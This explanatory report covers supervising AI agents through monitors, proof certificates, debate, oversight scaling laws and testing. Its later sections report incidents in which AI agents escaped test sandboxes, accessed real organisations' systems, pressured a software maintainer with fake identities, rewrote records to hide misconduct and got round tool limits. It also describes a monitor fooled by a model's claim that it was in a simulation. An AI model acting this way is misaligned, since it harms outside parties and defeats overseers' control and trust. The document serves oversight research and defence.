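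The refund automaton fits this interpretation because an observer can read its "waiting" state as the belief that no approval has arrived, and its "approved" state as the belief that one has. The supervisor needs these beliefs to enforce the rule, but none about the agent's intentions or reasoning. Therefore, neither version of the theorem supports the claim that a supervisor must be as capable as the agent.

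### Predicting a program and checking a run

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs compute, not how they are written, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

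Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used closely related reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people could also tell whether any harmless program T finishes on a given input. It would only need to check a new program that runs T on that input and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another program finishes, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

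A monitor has an easier task than predicting whether the agent will ever propose an unapproved refund. It checks for approval when the agent proposes a refund. If the trace contains 40 events, the refund automaton looks up 40 entries in its table and reaches a verdict, even if nobody could have predicted what the agent would do next.

The impossibility proofs also don't depend on the relative ability of the checker and the program it checks. They apply to every checker, however intelligent, and a checker can fail on even a very short program. The proofs are therefore no reason to choose a more capable supervisor. They don't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that handles only programs written in a restricted style.

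The problem arises again when the agent submits a program. If the agent proposes new billing code, a rule that the code must never overpay a customer applies to every future run of that code. The trace records exactly what the agent submitted, but the supervisor has to predict what the code will do.

### When checking stays easy

What a supervisor must be able to do depends on how hard the rule is to check. For some rules this is unaffected by the agent's ability, and for others the task gets harder as the agent improves:

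| Rule | What the check requires | Effect of a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before refund | Find a matching approval number | None |
| Change only files in the billing folder | Compare the files' real locations | None |
| The new code must pass the existing tests | Run the tests | It may write code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere |
| The change must do only what staff requested | Understand the request and the code | It can disguise an extra change better |
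| The code must contain no hidden flaw | Consider every input and every kind of flaw | It can hide flaws that no reviewer has seen before |

The first two checks stay easy only while the agent cannot change the approval records, the files' reported locations or the supervisor itself. A more capable agent would be better at finding ways to change them. The shop therefore still has to protect the supervisor's software and keep the payment keys away from the agent, but this is a computer security problem that doesn't require the supervisor to match the agent at contracts or customer service.

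More capable agents also produce more work. If an agent makes 20 code changes a day and a person spends ten minutes on each, review takes a little over three hours. At 2,000 changes a day, it would take 333 hours. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that the effort of governing each change must fall as the rate of change rises, or busy people will skip the checks. It recommends making checks mechanical wherever possible and reserving human effort for decisions, which are rarer than changes.

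The same paper requires coverage to grow with the agents' scope, so that every decision an agent relies on has a record and every system boundary it crosses has a contract. This may be the hardest condition to meet. A shop that gives its agent access to suppliers, advertising and payroll needs rules for all three, and the staff who write the rules may not know how a very capable agent could combine those systems.

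### Harm that breaks no rule

A series of permitted steps can still cause harm. With four tools and ten calls, there are more than a million possible sequences, even ignoring the arguments. Staff cannot review them all, and a capable agent may find a harmful one they never considered. For example, it might learn which description of a broken lamp always gets the policy tool's approval, then use it to get valid approvals for 500 undeserved refunds.

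The shop could recognise this scheme only after someone had thought of it, but it can limit the damage from schemes it doesn't recognise. If the supervisor allows no more than $2,000 in refunds a day across all orders, a scheme that works through refunds can cost the shop at most $2,000 a day, even if it is too subtle for any of the staff to understand. A cap on the total refunded per order, like the one in the refund rules, does the same on a smaller scale. But each cap limits only the quantity it counts, so a cap on payments doesn't stop the agent from gradually revealing customers' addresses.

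Other harm happens outside the trace. Suppose the agent asks a manager to approve an exception and writes a request so persuasive that almost anyone would agree. The supervisor correctly finds that a manager approved the payment under her own login. But now the manager, instead of the supervisor, has to judge an argument from a system that understands contracts and people better than she does. The shop can help by giving her the order, the photos and the customer's own words in a fixed form, without the agent's argument. It can also require two people to approve large exceptions, although the same text may persuade both.

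The shop can avoid many of these gaps by allowing only actions that are easy to check, but it then loses some of the agent's usefulness. A very capable agent might notice from a few unusual claims that a supplier is packing lamps badly. If it may only look up orders, issue refunds and send fixed emails, it has no permitted way to tell anyone. The shop loses more when the agent is more capable, because a better agent can do more useful things that no existing rule covers. The shop could let the agent send proposals to staff without carrying them out, but staff would again have to judge ideas they might not have had themselves.

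### Certificates and AI-written mathematics

An agent can sometimes make its work easier to check by supplying a certificate, which is extra evidence that accompanies an answer. The shop's approval numbers are a simple example, since the agent has to obtain the number and the supervisor only has to look it up.

Proof checking in mathematics is a strong example of this idea. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof as code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, without needing to find the proof or understand why anyone would think of it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the "trust bottleneck" that Lean addresses: no researcher can personally verify everything.

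In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs that their users could not have found. In August, Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI released Lean code with the solutions and put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

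Failed attempts matter much less when the checker is reliable. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which ten are correct. A human reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs would accept about 50 of them, so at most one in six accepted proofs would be correct. A proof-checking kernel that never accepts an invalid proof would accept only the ten correct ones, however many bad ones the model wrote.

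Errors soon appeared in some of the unchecked work. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected there would be more errors. Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn did.

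### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof can be correct and still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A straightforward attempt to write this in Lean uses its natural number type, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

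In this case someone would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be easy to prove. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so the error lies with any reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been verified.

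An expert can easily check a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the theorem's terms. For some of these groups, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thought the proof's existence was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

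Running the check can also take considerable computing resources. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had used an internal model to formalise a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. When the blogger tried to check it, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger had isolated the code first, because AI-written code could in theory delete files when it runs.

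The last step of the competence argument applies here too, because someone has to verify that the checker works. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding faults in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean's developers published two reports in August on faults that could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. A capable agent could try to get its work accepted by looking for such a fault instead of a proof.

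Lean's developers responded by adding four independently usable kernels, so anyone can check the same proof with all of them. Claude models wrote one of these kernels in Lean under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler fault could still cause a wrong answer, so the developers made a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same checking method. The same fault is very unlikely to affect both versions. Some things still go unchecked, but the series of checks ends in a few small programs that people can compare and try to break, rather than in an even more capable mind.

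The shop could ask for similar evidence about its billing code. The agent would supply a proof that the code never refunds more than the approved amount on an order, and a proof-checking kernel would verify it. Staff would read only the specification. If the specification omitted refunds that staff make by hand, the shop could overpay even with a valid proof. "No hidden flaw" can't be a specification until someone lists what counts as a flaw.

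### Debate, assisted judges and weak-to-strong training

Many judgements have no certificate that a kernel can check. For example, whether a code change does only what staff requested depends on what staff meant. Research on scalable oversight tries to help the judge in such cases.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue opposing sides before a judge. One model might argue that a code change is safe, while the other argues that it contains an unrequested feature. The critic has to name a particular line and explain what it does, and the defender has to answer. A judge who could not review a thousand lines may be able to follow an argument about one of them. Irving and colleagues drew on a theoretical result that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to questions far too hard to solve alone.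 The method relies on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

Proposals for recursive assistance appeared in the same year. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suggested that a person could split a hard question into parts, give these to AI assistants and combine the answers. The next assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Leike and colleagues proposed using already trained models to help people evaluate the next model. Both methods have trouble with tasks that do not divide well. For example, two parts of a program may each look harmless but together leak customer data.

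In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from examples labeled by a less capable one. The student became more accurate than its teacher, though less accurate than when trained on correct labels. One explanation is that the student already has the relevant knowledge and mainly learns from the labels which task to perform. If so, the student may ignore the teacher's scattered mistakes but still learn a consistent one, such as labeling every polite request for approval as genuine.

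As with consent to store credit, a fixed rule could use any of these methods to evaluate a single predicate, such as whether a code change is within scope.

### How success depends on the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They set up four games between a Guard, which performs the oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. From the win rates between many pairs of models, they gave each model Elo scores like those of chess players. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

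p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard whose Elo score for the game is 400 points below its opponent's therefore wins about 9% of games. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They found that skill at a game usually rises in a straight line with general ability, but at a different rate for each game and role.

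They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

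The result for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while a Guard that acts at random in the other games almost never wins. More promisingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not become better at misleading them. But debaters might cooperate to deceive a judge, and some positions might be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

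The researchers estimated the success rates from the fitted lines rather than by counting games won. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis tested won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often but did not hide them better. The 10% estimate assumes that the trends continue for stronger models. The rates are also not a forecast for current systems, because the researchers instructed the models to deceive and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

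The estimates also allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the gap in general ability is 400 points and each point is worth one point in the game for both sides. The formulas give these results:

| Number of steps | Guard leads by 400 points when general ability is equal | Neither side leads when general ability is equal |
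|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but every extra step adds another chance to fail. Dividing the task helps only when the game favours the Guard. Even a high success rate may not be enough if the contest is repeated. By the paper's formula, if control has a 10% chance of failing permanently with each new generation of models, it has a 50% chance of failing within about seven generations.

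Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which greater ability helps the Houdini little. Their model also includes a plateau beyond which more intelligence no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw between perfect players. Looking up an approval number is close to such a plateau, since even a far more capable agent cannot make a missing number appear without tampering with the records. A procedural rule therefore gives the shop the kind of oversight they recommend, as long as the agent has to follow it.

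### Choosing the monitor's model

When a rule needs a model-based check, an organization must choose between the most capable model available and an older one that it has more reason to trust. OpenAI chose its strongest model to review its coding agents, but if that model began to scheme against its developers, it might also decline to report a copy of itself.

The argument for using the strongest model as the monitor is that it recognises more. A weaker one may not understand an unusual command or notice that two distant steps belong together. OpenAI has found that its agents misbehave mostly because they are too eager to finish a task, and a monitor has no reason to conceal such misbehaviour. But a more capable monitor does not always give better verdicts, as happened with Codex's stronger checker on vague requests.

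One reason to use an older model as the supervisor is that its limits are better known. People have used and tested it for longer, and it may be incapable of subtle deception. Trusted monitoring, a technique from AI control research, relies on this. But an older model is not necessarily cheaper to run, and a small model trained to imitate a newer one may have inherited its faults.

Some invented figures show where the two sides differ. Suppose a strong monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions if it is honest and none if it colludes with the agent, while an older monitor catches 70% and never colludes. The strong monitor catches more on average as long as the chance of collusion is below about 26%. The figure to compare with that threshold is the chance that the monitor colludes when the agent is deliberately trying to cause harm. If the monitor and agent are copies of the same model, that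 chance could be high even if such agents are very rare. The chance of collusion should be close to zero when the agent makes an honest mistake.

The two kinds of danger need different monitors, and OpenAI runs several on each session, including older models. In the example, using both monitors would catch at least 70% of dangerous actions even if the strong one always colluded. But it would also produce more false alarms, and the two models may miss many of the same cases, as the two model judges did in Chenglin Yang's tests. The shop can depend less on either model by asking a narrower question. An older model may be good enough to judge whether a customer agreed to store credit, even if it could not review a thousand lines of code.

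### Replacing monitors over time

An older monitor falls further behind each time the agent improves. *Trustworthy Computing*, an essay from a series written mostly in 2018, proposes giving every monitor a limited life. It describes a hypothetical group of AI systems that agree to restrain any member that tries to improve itself too fast. Each member has a monitor with access to that member's internal workings. The monitor receives a fixed amount of computing time over a fixed number of days, and its code is open to everyone, including the system it supervises.

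Shortly before a monitor's time runs out, a more capable one takes over, also for a limited period. The overlap gives the supervised system an unbroken record of compliance. It also guards against changes that the old monitor lacked the ability or computing time to understand. According to the essay, short tasks also leave less room for a program's understanding of its goals to drift from what its designers intended.

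The proposal works much better for ordinary code than for AI models. Everyone can read a short program before agreeing to it, but publishing the billions of numbers that make up a language model doesn't reveal how it will behave. Each time the monitor is replaced, someone therefore has to decide again whether to trust one that is more capable than the last. The essay reduces this difficulty by assuming that the members stay close in ability. Its small steps resemble nested oversight and have the same weakness if one step fails.

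One part of the design, the "Gateway", doesn't need to be replaced. It grants or withholds computing resources under rules the members have agreed on, a mechanical task that, according to the essay, doesn't require much ability. The refund supervisor is a gateway for payments. Every few months, the shop may have to replace the model that interprets customers' replies, but the program that matches approval numbers can stay the same for as long as the rule does.

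The hardest role in the essay is the "Sheriff", which must stop a system that has escaped its limits and is improving rapidly. To do this, the Sheriff must improve even faster. It may then become too complex for the members or any monitor to check, and it might refuse to stand down afterwards. The essay argues that designing a Sheriff is still easier than designing a system to govern indefinitely, because the Sheriff's task is short and specific, but it offers no way to guarantee that the Sheriff will stand down.

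## Testing a supervisor and keeping it in working order

Before the refund supervisor handles real money, the shop needs to know how often it will block a valid refund or allow an invalid one. Four kinds of test answer different parts of this question. The first is the cheapest and can't affect any customer, so it makes sense to run them in this order:

| Test | What the shop does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
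|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the monitor on recorded sessions | Which past actions the monitor would have blocked | How the agent reacts to a block |
| Live run | Lets the agent work with the supervisor active, on a copy of the payment system | Whether the agent corrects itself, gives up or tries another way | How the supervisor copes with attacks that the test leaves out |
| Held-out attacks | Has outsiders write attacks that the developers never see | Whether improvements work on unfamiliar cases | How common such attacks are |
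| Comparison | Gives the same cases to the people who approve refunds now | Whether the supervisor improves on current practice | Whether either is good enough |

In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed evaluation of auto mode, its model-based supervisor for Claude Code. Anthropic was making auto mode the default for several groups of customers at the time, so it had an interest in a good result.

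### Replaying recorded sessions

In a replay, the monitor reads old traces and lists the actions it would have blocked. The shop could replay last month's traces in minutes, read every block and discover, for example, that the approval rule also stops staff from correcting a mistyped refund. After changing the rule, the shop could replay the same traces and compare the results. If the traces contain thousands of valid refunds and no known violations, they give a good estimate of the false positive rate but none of the false negative rate.

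A replay becomes unreliable after the first block. Suppose in one recording the agent pays $50 and then emails the customer about it. The monitor flags the payment, but the recording continues as if the money had gone out. A live agent would have received the refusal and might then have paid $42, asked staff for help or split the payment. From replays, the shop can count the sessions in which the monitor would have blocked an action, but not how many of them would have ended well.

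Resampling partly fills this gap. The tester restarts the model from the blocked step, adds the refusal to its history and records what the model does next. Anthropic uses this method but warns that a single step in a session another model began may not predict how a model would behave if it did the whole task itself.

### Running the agent with the supervisor active

For a live test, the shop would have the agent work through the same invented cases twice, first with the supervisor on and then with it off. Without the second run, nobody could tell whether the supervisor prevented violations or the agent would have avoided them anyway.

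Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or a data leak.

| Agent | Successful attacks without automatic review | Successful attacks with automatic review |
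|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the latest Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The absence of successful attacks with auto mode is weak evidence that it works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded without auto mode, with 720 attempts against each of three models. Codex's reviewer let a larger share of attacks succeed, but its effect was much clearer, as it cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42 out of 720. The testers tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who can practise against the current agent and its supervisor may do better.

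Live tests should also include harmless tasks, because the number of blocks doesn't show whether they were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But at the original design's 0.4% false positive rate, a session with 25 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken denial. Someone has to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

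### Attacks the developers have not seen

If developers adjust a supervisor after every failed test, it will eventually pass, even if the changes help only with those cases. They can detect this by testing it on a second set of cases that someone else has kept secret from them.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier in a two-week pilot. It inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. When Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

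That 2% matters because it applies to a much larger group. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses. The new errors would cancel almost a third of the improvement. After each change, the shop should rerun all its earlier cases, including those the supervisor already handled correctly.

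Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure may make the new version look better than it is, because one of the sets contains the attacks that Anthropic used to improve it. The announcement gives no false positive rate for the new version, which might catch more attacks partly by blocking more of everything. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

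Secret test cases lose their value once the developers have studied them. If the developers learn which attacks got through and fix the supervisor to stop them, they need new cases for the next test.

### Comparing auto mode with human reviewers

The acceptable miss rate for a supervisor depends partly on what would happen without it. Claude Code's users had previously approved commands themselves, so Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval.

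A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, and its figures work out as follows:

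| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

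The testers would have added little as a second check, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. An organisation may gain almost nothing by asking busy staff to approve everything the classifier allows.

The study's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a year's work might read a command more carefully than someone who is paid by the session. But knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual. Outside the study, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with inattention but does not prove it, since most requests are harmless.

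The commands were also clearly dangerous. The study did not test how people compare with auto mode on vague requests, where Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most unauthorised actions, or how well people review other kinds of decision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them one meaningful choice instead of dozens of small ones. The result therefore supports replacing habitual clicking with auto mode. If the shop's staff approve ten hardship cases a day with the customer's letter in front of them, they may do far better than 13.6%, and the shop would have to measure how well they do before replacing them.

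Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

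Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these shares may not reflect how safe each mode is. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Flagging could also bias the comparison against auto mode. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work. Anthropic could avoid both problems by randomly assigning users to the two modes and grading a random sample of sessions from each.

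### Reading small samples

The comparison with testers includes more than a thousand cases, so chance has little effect on it. Other figures for auto mode come from far fewer cases. For example, the original design's 17% miss rate is based on 52 real cases.

If the true miss rate is p, the observed rate in n independent cases will be within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p about 95% of the time. The plausible true rates are the values of p for which the observed rate falls inside this range. For nine misses in 52 cases, this gives the range of about 9% to 30% mentioned earlier. A classifier with a 9% miss rate would be expected to miss about five cases, so nine would be unlucky but possible. With a 30% miss rate, about 16 misses would be typical, and nine would be lucky.

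When a test finds no misses, a common shortcut is to take 3/n as the highest plausible miss rate, where n is the number of cases tested. If the shop's supervisor blocks all 300 different invalid refunds in a test, its miss rate on refunds of that kind is probably below 1%. With only 30 refunds, the miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Trajectory Labs ran 720 attempts per model, but these were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would suggest a true rate below about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

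The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard correction estimates the effective number of cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, which puts the limit at 2.3%. A test with no successful attacks gives no way to estimate ρ. Running 720 different scenarios once each would therefore have been more informative than running 72 scenarios ten times, though it would also have taken much more work to prepare.

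No such calculation covers kinds of attack that the testers never thought of.

### Incidents in runs that nobody was watching

These tests measure how well a supervisor works when it is connected to the agent. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found harmful actions in runs that had no suitable monitor.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests, in which a model has to find hidden data on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error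 had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, knew about it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If seven runs are harmful and reviewers check 5% of all runs, they have only about a 30% chance of seeing any of the harmful ones. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything either. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months.

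The first search covered 141,006 runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a batch of runs that also had access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including other kinds of test and training runs. This search did not rely on staff knowing in advance which environments had a connection. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

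The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

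On 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitor that followed the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

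A similar failure might occur in the shop if someone connected a test copy of the refund agent to the real payment system by mistake. The shop could detect this by comparing the payment system's list of refunds with the supervisor's log every night. Any refund without a verdict in the log must have bypassed the supervisor, so the check works even if nobody knows the test copy exists.

### What other monitors would have caught

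Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents through monitors that had not been active at the time. These monitors included auto mode and an offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Behaviour after a block, in a few resampled runs | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which auto mode blocked again | Flagged about 1% of actions |
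| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | Flagged the incident |

Anthropic suspects that auto mode did badly on the internal model because the session looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. Auto mode stops a session only after 20 blocks, so at a 7% block rate, an agent would take nearly 290 actions on average before being stopped.

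The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and kept the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But in the internal model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A designer could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and send a session to a person if either check raises an alarm. This would cost more and produce more false alarms.

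The security filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three incidents, usually very early. They react to the opening instructions, which describe an attack exercise, so they would also stop legitimate tests, and Anthropic leaves them off for those. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the incidents, but it built them after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind.

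### The changes after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and paused its own tests for a shorter time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused some training. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

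Anthropic also asked its testing partners to give a monitor the scope of each exercise. The scope lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and the monitor ends the run if the agent goes beyond it. A program can check each connection against a list of permitted addresses regardless of what the model believes, which is difficult to establish. Anthropic spent weeks analyzing whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation and reached only a tentative answer. For the shop's test agent, the scope could be a set of invented order numbers, and any real order number would end the run.

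To catch mistakes in the set-up, testers should verify the network settings before every evaluation. They should also check that the task is solvable, because agents tend to look for forbidden routes when no permitted one works. Limits should be phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

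In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

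The last two kinds of case are especially relevant to procedural supervision, because a restriction was already in place and Claude found a way around it. The shop could have the same problem if it limited the refund tool but still let the agent issue store credit.

### Who may change the rules

A supervisor can lose much of its effect through small exceptions. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain shell commands to run without asking for permission. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

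Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, and administrators can set one mode for their whole organisation. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

The shop could make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen one. Any manager could lower the refund limit or stop the agent immediately, but raising the limit would require two managers to approve it and someone to rerun the tests. Each exception could expire after a month unless someone renews it. If the shop uses a coding agent to maintain the supervisor, that agent should only propose changes, and a person should approve them.

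The shop also needs to repeat its tests when a model changes, even if the rules stay the same. A new agent may make different mistakes, and a new monitor may judge the same mistake differently. AISI admits that it accepted the risks of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider them quickly enough as models became more capable. Scheduled reviews, for example every three months and before each change of model, would make such delays less likely.

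### Protected logs and verified monitors

When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity on a public website to make it look harmless. An agent that can write to its own log could alter that in the same way. The supervisor should therefore write the log itself and store it on a machine that the agent cannot log in to. Chained hashes, as in aiAuthZ, make later changes visible. The agent might also interfere with logging, for example by filling the disk, so the supervisor should refuse any payment it cannot record.

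The monitor's own code can contain mistakes too. Researchers built VeriMon, a monitor for rules about order, time and data, and proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that its algorithm gives the correct verdicts. They also ran it and two existing monitors on the same rules and events, and differences in the verdicts revealed errors in the unverified programs. The shop could likewise run a verified monitor overnight on the day's traces and investigate any verdict that differs from the live monitor's.

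The proof covers only the step from formal events and rules to a verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found that their conversion program counted calls to Slack as approvals. The proof would not have revealed this error, because every monitor would have received the same wrong events. A verified monitor would also enforce a $420 limit if someone had typed an extra zero. The shop still needs its invented test sessions to catch these mistakes.

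### Drills

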